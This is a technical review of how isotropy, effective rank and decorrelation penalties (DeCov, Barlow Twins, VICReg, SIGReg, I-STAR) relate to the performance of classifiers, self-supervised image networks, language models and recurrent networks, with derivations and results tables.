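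The correlation reversed sign for eight text encoders that Yadav fine-tuned to classify sentiment. The most accurate had a participation ratio of 1.27 and the least accurate had 4.43. The correlation between accuracy and participation ratio was −0.96, and controlling for size weakened it only to −0.90. Four encoders fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another showed the same pattern.

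The abstract reports a correlation of 0.69 between a geometric measure and "representation quality" across 15 decoder language models, which doesn't show that isotropy predicts language-model performance. The quality measure is the participation ratio of the last layer, and the geometric measure is the logarithm of that ratio divided by its value in the first layer. The two share a component, and neither measures accuracy.

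Yadav also claims a causal effect, because adding noise to a classifier's final states raised the participation ratio and lowered accuracy. But noise destroys information, which is enough to explain the drop in accuracy. The result is also the opposite of the ImageNet comparison, where a higher participation ratio went with better accuracy.

*Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation* (2026) compares multilingual language models with monolingual ones. The average cosine distance between centred states in a sentence was about 0.02 lower in the multilingual models. The analysis accounts for the number of parameters but not training length. It relates isotropy to the number of languages, so it doesn't test whether isotropy improves accuracy.

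A large model can work despite extreme anisotropy. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compared the embedding spaces of six large language models and found that OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B was about 60 times as anisotropic as the next most anisotropic model.

### Neural collapse

Classifiers offer the clearest case of useful anisotropy. A classifier can keep training after it has labelled every training example correctly. Papyan, Han and Donoho showed in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) that its final-layer states then approach a simple arrangement. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) describes this neural collapse through four properties:

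- All states of a class shrink to a single point, the class mean.
- After subtracting the overall mean, the class means have equal lengths and equal angles between them.
- The classifier's weight vector for each class points in the same direction as the class mean.
- The classifier chooses the class with the nearest mean.

The angle follows from the second property. With K classes of equal size, the centred class means add up to zero. If they have length 1 and every pair has cosine c, the squared length of their sum is K + K(K − 1)c. Setting this to zero gives

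c = −1/(K − 1)

Two classes therefore lie in opposite directions, and three lie 120 degrees apart. The K means add up to zero, so they span only K − 1 dimensions. The variance is equal in those dimensions and zero in all others, so the participation ratio is K − 1. For 10 classes and 512 coordinates, the participation ratio is 9 and the IsoScore is about 0.016. The state looks extremely anisotropic by these measures, even though the class means are as far apart as possible.

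Another of Yadav's experiments is consistent with this. It used ResNet18, an image classifier with 512 coordinates in its final state, trained on a dataset with 10 classes. Keeping only the top nine principal components of that state lowered accuracy by 0.05 percentage points, while keeping only the top eight lowered it by 3 points.

Neural collapse may also explain why the sign reversed for the text encoders. Two sentiment classes can be separated along one direction, so a participation ratio near 1 may indicate that an encoder has separated them cleanly. A thousand image classes can use up to 999 directions, so a low participation ratio may indicate that some classes overlap. Yadav did not test this explanation.

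*Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that collapse develops gradually, and that Papyan and colleagues found better generalisation and robustness as training continued into this phase. The extra training also changes other things, so this doesn't prove that collapse caused the improvement.

The argument doesn't transfer easily to language models. Their classes are the tokens of the vocabulary, usually tens of thousands, but the ideal arrangement fits at most d + 1 classes in d dimensions. With exactly d + 1 classes, the class means fill all d directions evenly and the IsoScore is 1. Neural collapse therefore produces anisotropy only when there are few classes compared with the width. *Linguistic Collapse* also lists training past zero error as a condition. Language models don't normally meet it, because the same words can have several plausible continuations.

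### Do clusters rule out isotropy?

Mickus and Attieh claim more broadly that a cloud of points can't be isotropic and also have well-defined clusters. They measure clusters with the silhouette score, which compares a point's average distance to its own class with its average distance to the nearest other class. A good score requires small distances within classes and large distances between them, whereas they argue that isotropy requires large distances between all points. A linear classifier also benefits when points in the same class are close together, so training one should reduce isotropy.

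A calculation with two equally large classes shows when the conflict matters. Suppose the class means lie at +m and −m along one direction, and each class has variance 1 in every direction. The variance of the whole cloud is 1 + m² along that direction and 1 along the others, so

PR = (d + m²)² / ((1 + m²)² + d − 1)

The best linear classifier puts its boundary halfway between the means.

| Distance m | Classification error | IsoScore, 10 coordinates | IsoScore, 1,000 coordinates |
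|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.92 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.53 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.26 | 0.93 |
| 10 | almost 0 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

With 10 coordinates, separating the classes along one direction greatly reduces isotropy. With 1,000, a linear classifier can be 99.9% accurate while the IsoScore stays at 0.93. This accuracy doesn't require tight clusters. The silhouette score is only about 0.01, because variation in the other 999 directions makes distances within a class almost as large as those between classes.

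Tight clusters can be isotropic if there are enough of them. Three equally large classes, each shrunk to one corner of an equilateral triangle in two dimensions, have the best possible silhouette score. Their variance is also equal in both directions, so their IsoScore is 1. This contradicts the general claim that clustering and isotropy conflict. The derivation fails because it replaces isotropy with the total squared distance between points, which depends on how large the variances are rather than how equal they are. The conflict does occur when a few tight classes lie in a space with many dimensions, as in neural collapse.

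Mickus and Attieh trained existing sentence and word vectors directly, together with a linear classifier, on four tasks. As training proceeded, silhouette scores rose and IsoScores fell, with correlations between −0.81 and −0.98. They measured both scores on the training data, so the results show how optimisation changes the vectors, not how well the classifiers generalise. They acknowledge that isotropy might still help on new data by keeping vectors from fitting one set of classes too closely.

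Their account helps explain the conflicting results on different tasks. Isotropy has mostly helped on tasks that require graded comparisons, such as word similarity, document retrieval or matching sentences across languages. If sentences cluster by language, for example, a French sentence may lie closer to an unrelated French one than to its English translation. By contrast, earlier work on text clustering found better clusters in anisotropic spaces. One exception to this pattern is a study of models fine-tuned for sentence similarity, which found that enforcing isotropy made them worse.

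### When a higher effective rank helps and when it hurts

*Isotropic Yet Undecodable* (Santoso, Fadil and colleagues, 2026) examines how much a simple readout, ridge regression, depends on the geometry of a state. Ridge regression predicts a number from a weighted sum of the state's coordinates and penalises large weights.

Suppose the target is Σ θᵢgᵢ, where the gᵢ are independent normal variables with variance 1. The state contains each gᵢ along its own direction, stretched to variance λᵢ. If w is the readout's weight for one direction and α the strength of the penalty, the readout minimises

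(θ − w√λ)² + αw²

The best weight is w = θ√λ/(λ + α). Putting this back into the first term and adding up the directions gives the prediction error:

error = Σᵢ α²θᵢ² / (λᵢ + α)²

Directions with little variance need large weights, so the penalty affects them most. The state contains the same information however its directions are stretched, as long as no λᵢ is zero.

Santoso and colleagues then divide the directions into a high-variance group and a low-variance group, with equal variances inside each. They raise the effective rank by shifting variance from the first group to the second while keeping the total fixed. They prove that this shift increases the error if the share of the target in the high-variance group exceeds a threshold, and reduces it if the share is below that threshold. The same shift can therefore reduce the error on one task and increase it on another.

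In their numerical example with two directions and a penalty of α = 1, the variances change from (1.8, 0.2) to (1.2, 0.8), which raises the effective rank from 1.38 to 1.96.

| Where the target lies | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| High-variance direction | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Low-variance direction | 0.69 | 0.31 |

By the theorem's formula, the threshold falls from about 0.93 to 0.65 over this change, so a higher rank helps at first unless the target lies almost entirely in the high-variance direction. Santoso and colleagues also prove that equal variances give the smallest error for the worst-placed target. Isotropy is therefore a sensible choice when the later task is unknown, but a network whose states are trained for one task can do better by giving more variance to the directions that matter for it. As the penalty approaches zero, the difference between the geometries disappears.

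Isotropy doesn't guarantee that a state contains the right information. Santoso and colleagues construct an encoder that receives a text and unrelated random numbers, but outputs only the random numbers. Because these are independent and normally distributed, the state is perfectly isotropic, yet nobody can recover any of the text from it. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's comparison suggests something similar for trained networks, since Mamba's states were more evenly spread than Pythia's but held little extra usable information.

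Santoso and colleagues found that trained encoders with almost the same effective rank can also differ greatly in performance. They trained encoders to turn text with spelling errors and other corruption into a sequence of vectors. One encoder learned to match its own vectors for the clean text, and another learned to predict the clean text itself. Their effective ranks, computed after averaging each sequence into one vector, were 15.76 and 15.82. But when the researchers used the vectors of a corrupted text to find its clean version among 40,000 candidates, the first encoder succeeded 13.5% of the time and the second 98.8%.

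A third encoder, which also learned to predict the clean text, had an effective rank of only 4.8 but still found the right text 97% of the time, even when it had to estimate the text's length. Each encoder was trained only once, and the training methods differed in several ways, so these comparisons can't isolate what caused the gap. But they show that effective rank can fail to reflect a large difference in how much of the text a simple readout can recover.

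## When a decorrelation regulariser is needed and what it does

Whether a network needs a penalty against constant or redundant hidden states depends mainly on the rest of its loss. A classifier whose hidden state is the same for every image gives every image the same probabilities. With ten equally common classes, its loss is then at least ln 10 ≈ 2.3, so training moves it away from this solution. A language model with a constant state could predict only the overall frequencies of tokens. But some networks learn from unlabelled images by matching their outputs for two versions of the same image, and a constant output reduces their matching loss to zero.

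A classifier or language model can therefore learn without a decorrelation penalty, although adding one might still improve it. A network trained only to make its outputs match needs something to prevent it from producing the same output for every input, and a decorrelation penalty is one of several options.

### Supervised networks: DeCov

Cogswell, Ahmed and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing Overfitting in Deep Networks by Decorrelating Representations*, studied image classifiers that overfit, meaning they do much better on training images than on new ones. Before adding any penalty, they trained a network on different amounts of data from CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. More data reduced both overfitting and the covariances between hidden coordinates, and so did dropout. Dropout also lowered the covariances in AlexNet, a larger classifier trained on ImageNet.

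These observations show that ordinary training choices can change how coordinates relate to each other. However, the study measured covariances, which also shrink when activations become smaller, so the correlations themselves may not have fallen.

To find out whether lower covariance reduces overfitting, Cogswell and colleagues added a penalty called DeCov to the loss:

DeCov = ½ (‖C‖² − ‖diag(C)‖²) = ½ Σ Cⱼₖ²  (summed over all j ≠ k)

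Here ‖C‖² is the sum of all squared entries of the covariance matrix C, and the second term removes the variances on the diagonal. The gradient for coordinate j on input i is proportional to

Σₖ Cⱼₖ (hᵢₖ − μₖ)  (summed over all k ≠ j)

On a given input, coordinate k therefore affects coordinate j only if the two vary together and k is far from its average. For example, a coordinate that responds to cats' ears stays near its average on pictures without cats, so it has little effect on other coordinates there.

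The table gives accuracy in percent on images outside the training set.

| Task | Neither | Dropout | DeCov | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-hand digit of a pair | 96.75 | 97.39 | 97.99 | 97.81 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75.24 | 77.45 | 79.72 | 79.75 |
| CIFAR-10, larger network | 77.38 | 79.93 | 81.63 | 81.68 |
| CIFAR-100 | 38.52 | 43.55 | 40.34 | 45.10 |
| ImageNet, Network in Network | 58.67 | 58.95 | 58.85 | 59.08 |

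In the digit task, Cogswell and colleagues built a false association into the training data. A left-hand digit from 0 to 4 always appeared with a right-hand digit from 5 to 9, but the test pairs had no such pattern. The left digit predicts the right one better than the right predicts the left, so the association should harm predictions of the right digit more. DeCov beat dropout by 0.6 percentage points on the right digit and 0.3 on the left, as expected if DeCov weakens features that mix the two digits.

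DeCov improved accuracy in every row of the table, but dropout alone did better on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. In AlexNet, dropout's lead was about two points at higher image resolutions. Weight decay reached only 75.29% on CIFAR-10, so the benefit of DeCov doesn't come simply from smaller weights. Adding DeCov while fine-tuning networks trained with dropout did not improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it slightly. The networks are small and old by current standards, so these results are mostly of historical interest.

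A network can also lower the DeCov penalty by shrinking its activations, without decorrelating them. Halving the activations divides the penalty by 16, and doubling the weights of the next layer keeps the predictions the same. The penalty is zero when all activations are zero. This weakness matters less in a classifier than in other settings, because the main loss rules out activations of exactly zero and weight decay discourages the larger weights.

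### Why matching two views allows collapse

Self-supervised image networks learn without labels. For each image, training creates two views by random cropping, colour changes and similar alterations. The simplest loss is the average squared distance between the network's outputs for the two views, ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖². Minimising this loss trains the network to ignore the alterations, but the loss is also zero if the network gives every image the same output, a failure called complete collapse.

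Rescaling every output coordinate to variance 1 prevents a constant output, but the network can still copy one feature into every coordinate. This is an extreme case of dimensional collapse, in which the outputs vary along far fewer directions than there are coordinates.

Such copies even lower the loss. If a coordinate has variance 1 and a correlation of ρ between the two views, its average squared difference is 2(1 − ρ). Suppose the most stable feature of the images has ρ = 0.97 and the next has ρ = 0.85. Two coordinates that both contain the first feature have a total loss of 0.12, compared with 0.36 if each contains a different feature.

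Hua, Wang and colleagues (2021) produced both kinds of collapse on CIFAR-10 in *On Feature Decorrelation in Self-Supervised Learning*. They trained ResNet-18 followed by a projector, a small extra network whose outputs are used to compute the loss. After training, they removed the projector, froze ResNet-18 and trained a linear classifier on its hidden states. The table gives the classifier's accuracy and three properties of the 128-coordinate projector output.

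| Treatment of the output | Accuracy | Mean standard deviation | Mean absolute correlation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.4% | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Coordinates rescaled to variance 1 | 70.9% | 1.00 | 0.99 | 7.01 |
| Whitened | 84.4% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 39.04 |

The network with the lowest loss learned the least useful features. The first row also shows that a low correlation alone doesn't rule out complete collapse, because the correlation is only 0.13 although the output is constant. If the loss is summed over all 128 coordinates, the other two losses correspond to average correlations between views of about 0.97 and 0.85, as in the example above.

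The variance constraint has to be strict. Batch normalisation usually multiplies each rescaled coordinate by a learned factor, which training can shrink to zero. With this factor included, accuracy fell to 10%, which is chance level for ten classes.

Whitening all coordinates at once requires more images per batch than coordinates. Hua and colleagues therefore whitened them in groups, which left correlations between groups. Assigning coordinates to groups at random lowered these correlations and improved accuracy on all four smaller datasets, for instance from 56.5% to 63.0% on CIFAR-100. Stronger decorrelation didn't always help. Increasing the group size from 64 to 128 raised the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier from 87.1% to 87.6% but lowered that of the linear classifier from 88.8% to 88.3%. On ImageNet, the method reached 65.2%, compared with 68.6% for the best method in the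 comparison.

These correlations describe the projector's output, which may differ from the hidden states used later. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) describes methods whose features collapse to different degrees after the projector but not before it. Decorrelation or collapse in the projector's output therefore doesn't guarantee the same in the hidden states.

SimSiam prevents collapse without a penalty on variance or correlation. It adds a small predictor network to one view's branch and blocks gradients through the other. In Hua and colleagues' comparison, it reached 86.6% on the STL-10 image dataset, slightly more than their own method's 86.0%. *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022) argues that the predictor learns the correlations between coordinates and that the resulting decorrelation helps to prevent collapse. If so, SimSiam is another case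 of decorrelation without an explicit regulariser.

### Barlow Twins and VICReg

*Barlow Twins* (2021) builds decorrelation into the loss itself. The method takes its name from the neuroscientist Horace Barlow, who proposed in 1961 that the brain reduces redundancy in sensory messages. Let Rⱼₖ be the correlation between coordinate j of the first view's output and coordinate k of the second's. The loss is

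Σⱼ (1 − Rⱼⱼ)² + λ Σ Rⱼₖ²  (second sum over all j ≠ k)

The first sum rewards agreement between the views. The second is the off-diagonal term, with a weight of λ.

*VICReg* (2021) separates variance from covariance. If Z and Z′ are the outputs for the two views, the loss is

λ s(Z, Z′) + μ [v(Z) + v(Z′)] + ν [c(Z) + c(Z′)]

where s is the mean squared distance between the views, λ, μ and ν are weights, and

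v(Z) = (1/d) Σⱼ max(0, 1 − σⱼ)
c(Z) = (1/d) Σ Cⱼₖ²  (summed over all j ≠ k)

The variance term v is positive whenever a coordinate's standard deviation σⱼ is below 1. The covariance term c is DeCov multiplied by 2/d.

If two features have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, both off-diagonal covariances are 0.5, so DeCov is ½(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.25. VICReg's covariance term is also 0.25 for each view, or 0.5 in total. If the two views produce identical features, the off-diagonal term of Barlow Twins is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The table adds three other cases, leaving out the weights and summing VICReg's terms over both views.

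| Standard deviations, correlation | DeCov | VICReg covariance | VICReg variance | Barlow Twins off-diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1, correlation 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 and 0.5, correlation 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.031 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | undefined |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | undefined |

In the third row, the features vary along a single axis. The second feature is constant, so its covariance with the first is zero, and the off-diagonal penalties of DeCov and VICReg are zero too. The participation ratio is only 1, however, and VICReg's variance term penalises this collapse.

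The variance term alone does not prevent features from duplicating each other. If both features are copies of one variable with variance 1, the variance term is zero, but the covariance term is 2. When both terms are zero, no coordinate is constant and no two are correlated, so the features use every available direction. They need not be isotropic, because the variance term allows standard deviations above 1. But larger features also increase the distance between the views, which discourages unnecessary variance.

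Barlow Twins has no separate variance term because a correlation already divides by the standard deviations. Shrinking the features therefore doesn't lower its penalty, and a constant feature can't reach the target correlation of 1 between views.

*Deciphering Barlow Twins* (Hansen, Jahrens and Martinetz, 2025) argues that this division matters more than redundancy reduction. Without it, the loss would use the average products of features from the two views, which form a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues. If none of the eigenvalues is zero, a linear projector can turn that matrix into the identity even when the network before it has random weights. The projector could therefore bring the loss to zero without the network learning anything.

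Suppose a feature contains a part with variance 1 that both views share and noise with variance 9 that differs between them. The average product of the two views is 1, so a loss that used this product without dividing by the feature's variance would not penalise the feature. The actual loss does penalise it, because the correlation is only 1/10. Hansen and colleagues prove their result only for exact minima and report no experiments, but the argument still shows that decorrelated projector outputs are weak evidence of useful learning. It also complements the isotropic but uninformative encoder that Santoso and colleagues constructed.

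The off-diagonal terms also have a noise floor. With N images per batch, two independent features of variance 1 have an average squared sample covariance of about 1/N. For d such features, VICReg's covariance term is therefore about (d − 1)/N per view. With 2,048 features and 256 images, the term is about 8 even if the true correlations are all zero.

### Penalties on the whole distribution

*Beyond Pairwise Correlations* (2024) points out that Barlow Twins decorrelates coordinates only in pairs. VICReg has the same limitation. The parabola example, with coordinates x and (x² − 1)/√2, satisfies both of VICReg's terms even though the first coordinate determines the second.

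SIGReg, which Balestriero and LeCun introduced in 2025 as part of the LeJEPA training method, checks the whole distribution of the states. It projects them onto random directions and tests whether each set of projected values follows a standard normal distribution. If the projections onto every possible direction do, the states follow an isotropic normal distribution and their coordinates are independent. The parabola fails this test because its second coordinate never falls below −0.71, whereas 24% of a standard normal distribution does.

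As mentioned earlier, Klindt and colleagues prove that this penalty, combined with matching views, can recover the variables behind the data up to a rotation or reflection if they are independent and normal. Each variable must also change between views according to

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

where η is fresh normal noise. The network must have as many outputs as there are variables.

The proof compares how strongly different functions of the variables correlate between views. A linear function has a correlation of ρ, a purely quadratic one such as (z² − 1)/√2 has ρ², and a cubic one has ρ³. With ρ = 0.9, these are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. Any nonlinear distortion therefore increases the distance between views, so the best network computes a linear function. The penalty restricts this function to rotations and reflections.

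This argument requires only that the outputs' covariance be the identity matrix, so VICReg should work as well as SIGReg under these conditions, and in simulations it did. Klindt and colleagues measured the share of variance in the true variables that a linear map could recover from the outputs. With either penalty, this share was above 99.9% for up to 2,048 variables. With 4,096 variables and batches of 256, it was only about two thirds for both. Increasing the batch size to 1,024 brought it back to 99.9% for SIGReg.

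The converse of the theorem is that, among worlds with independent variables, a stable distribution and additive noise, only normal variables guarantee linear recovery. Experimental results with other distributions were consistent with this, though SIGReg was more robust than VICReg when extreme values were common. In a simulated two-joint robot arm, the network recovered 95% of the variance in the joint angles when they were sampled from a normal distribution and changed little between views. When the images came from a controller moving the arm towards goals, overall recovery never exceeded 50%. This data violated several assumptions at once, so the drop can't be attributed to the distribution alone.

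Exact isotropy matters less than good matching between views. If ε measures the distance between the output covariance and the identity, and D measures how far the matching falls short of its optimum, the squared recovery error is at most

D + (ε + D)²

An ε of 0.1 adds an error of at most 0.01 when matching is perfect. Too much weight on the penalty can cause collapse, as it did in the simulations when SIGReg made up half of the total weight.

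In practice, nobody knows how many variables generated the data. Klindt and colleagues therefore varied the number of outputs while keeping eight true variables. With fewer than eight outputs, the network recovered a proportionate share of the variables. With more than eight, recovery stopped improving and the participation ratio fell below the number of outputs. Extra outputs can be uncorrelated with the first eight only if they contain noise or nonlinear functions of the same variables, which match less well across views. A practical way to estimate the number of variables is therefore to add outputs until the participation ratio falls below the number of outputs. So far, this has worked in simulations where the number of variables was known.

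### Language models: raising or lowering isotropy

Language models don't need a penalty to prevent complete collapse, so the question is whether changing their isotropy improves them. In *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, Rudman and Eickhoff tested this with a method called I-STAR. It adds IsoScore* to the ordinary loss L:

L + λ (1 − IsoScore*)

Rudman and Eickhoff fine-tuned BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT on nine language tasks, with five runs per setting. Their regulariser uses an isotropy score computed on the hidden states from all layers together. A positive weight λ makes these states more isotropic, and a negative one makes them less so.

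The best value of λ was negative for every model and task. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, lowering isotropy improved the average score in 21 of the 27 model and task combinations, made no difference in one and reduced it in five. The median gain was about 0.3 points, and many of the gains were within the variation between runs. I-STAR also had two extra settings to tune, which may have given it a small advantage. But scores generally fell as isotropy rose, most clearly in question answering, sentence similarity and a small logical inference task.

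Neural collapse could explain why lower isotropy helps in tasks with two or three classes. It is a less obvious explanation for question answering, where the model finds a passage in a text, or for sentence similarity, where it predicts a graded score.

Rudman and Eickhoff also tested CosReg, an older penalty on the average cosine similarity. It moved the mean vector towards zero but left the states highly anisotropic, with IsoScore* values between 0.004 and 0.007 on one task. With CosReg, ALBERT lost about five points on two of the nine tasks. A penalty aimed at the narrow cone can therefore hurt performance without making the variance more even.

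In *Shrink the longest*, Kudrjashov, Karpik and Klyshinsky (2025) tried to raise isotropy without breaking up useful clusters. Their method connects the states of each class in a batch with the shortest network of straight lines. It discards short lines as noise, divides the remaining lengths by their sum to get proportions pᵢ, and rewards a high entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. The entropy is 1.10 for three lines of equal length and 0.87 for lengths of 1, 1 and 4. Training therefore shortens the longest lines relative to the others.

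Kudrjashov and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa to recognise paraphrases (MRPC) and to judge whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA). For BERT, the leading direction's share of the centred variance fell from 0.73 to 0.48 on MRPC and from 0.66 to 0.47 on CoLA. BERT's score fell from 0.892 to 0.889 on MRPC and rose from 0.575 to 0.588 on CoLA. RoBERTa's scores rose by 0.003 and 0.001. A large change in geometry therefore had little effect on performance. They also cite a 2022 comparison by Ding and colleagues in which no isotropy method consistently improved results across tasks and models.

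I-STAR and the topological method are only partly opposed, because I-STAR changes the spread of all states across all layers, whereas the topological method acts on each class separately in the last layer. A classifier can benefit from a large distance between classes and still have well-spread states within each class. This may be why both methods slightly improved BERT on CoLA.

All these experiments concern fine-tuning. Rudman and Eickhoff note that a few epochs give a model little time to reorganise its states, so a penalty throughout pretraining might have a different effect. If the aim is only to remove the offset in the token vectors, Coupled Adam does so without a penalty.

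### Recurrent networks: decorrelation for faster learning

Decorrelation can also make learning faster. In a linear model with squared error, the covariance matrix of the inputs determines how quickly gradient descent learns in each direction. For two inputs with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, the matrix has eigenvalues of 1.5 and 0.5, so learning is three times as fast in one direction as in the other. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, learning is equally fast in every direction.

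García Fernández, Keemink and van Gerven (2024), in *Gradient-Free Training of Recurrent Neural Networks using Random Perturbations*, applied this idea to networks with one recurrent layer. They didn't add a penalty to the loss. Instead, a matrix D transforms the hidden state x into x* = Dx before the network uses it for the next step and for its output. D has its own learning rule:

D ← D − ε (x*x*ᵀ − diag(x*²)) D

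The expression in brackets contains the products of different coordinates and has zeros on its diagonal. If two coordinates tend to rise together, the update subtracts a little of each from the other. Because the diagonal is zero, small updates barely change the determinant of D, so the rule doesn't shrink all the coordinates to zero, a solution that would satisfy DeCov.

García Fernández and colleagues trained the networks to predict a chaotic time series, repeat a sequence from memory and forecast temperatures. With ordinary gradient-based training, decorrelation made no clear difference on the first two tasks. On 48-hour temperature forecasts, it sped up learning but gave worse predictions on new data. Decorrelation was more useful with a training method that estimates weight changes by adding random noise and observing the effect on the error. It brought that method's results closer to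 those of gradient-based training on the time series and the temperature forecasts.

García Fernández and colleagues then measured the remaining correlation in networks forecasting the weather one hour ahead. The best-performing settings lowered it substantially but didn't remove it. They conclude that the best performance requires a small amount of correlation. They also suggest that the other weights may need time to adjust to changes in D.

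If some correlation is useful in itself, a slower rule that eventually removes it would also reduce performance, but if the problem is only how fast D changes, a slower rule would do no harm. The study doesn't separate these two explanations, because the learning rate ε affects both how fast D changes and how much correlation remains. Wang's single-layer language model had almost uncorrelated coordinates without any such rule, but its average correlation was not zero either.

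### When to add a penalty and what to measure first

The evidence for a penalty is strongest when a collapsed state minimises the main loss and nothing else in training prevents collapse. In that case, the penalty should constrain variance as well as covariance, or use correlations between views as Barlow Twins does. SIGReg is worth trying if the underlying variables may have many extreme values, though the evidence that it helps in this case comes from simulations.

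The main reason to consider a decorrelation penalty in a supervised network is a large gap between training and test accuracy. Dropout is the natural comparison because it also lowered covariances and sometimes worked better. The DeCov results favour adding the penalty from the start of training rather than during fine-tuning. There is no good case for raising isotropy by default when fine-tuning language models. In recurrent networks, decorrelation looks most promising when the training method relies on noisy estimates instead of gradients.

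Someone who only needs better cosine comparisons or more reliable sparse autoencoders doesn't need a decorrelation penalty. They can centre or whiten the hidden states after training, which leaves the network's predictions unchanged and is easy to undo.

Before adding a penalty, it is worth checking the following:

- **Standard deviations and correlations together.** *Whitening Consistently Improves Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) uses both to detect collapse, along with a measure of anisotropy. Standard deviations near zero indicate complete collapse, whatever the correlations are. Normal standard deviations with correlations near 1 indicate dimensional collapse.
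- **The layer that people will use.** If a projector will be discarded, its output can't stand in for the hidden states before it.
- **The effect of width.** If the participation ratio stops growing as the output gets wider, the data may not contain enough stable variables to fill more directions. A stronger penalty could then fill them with noise or distorted copies.
- **The noise floor.** Comparing the off-diagonal term with its expected value for independent features shows how much of it comes from the batch size.
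- **Performance at several penalty weights, including zero.** For isotropy penalties, the comparison should include negative weights, since these gave the best results with I-STAR. The final score should come from data that played no part in choosing the weight.
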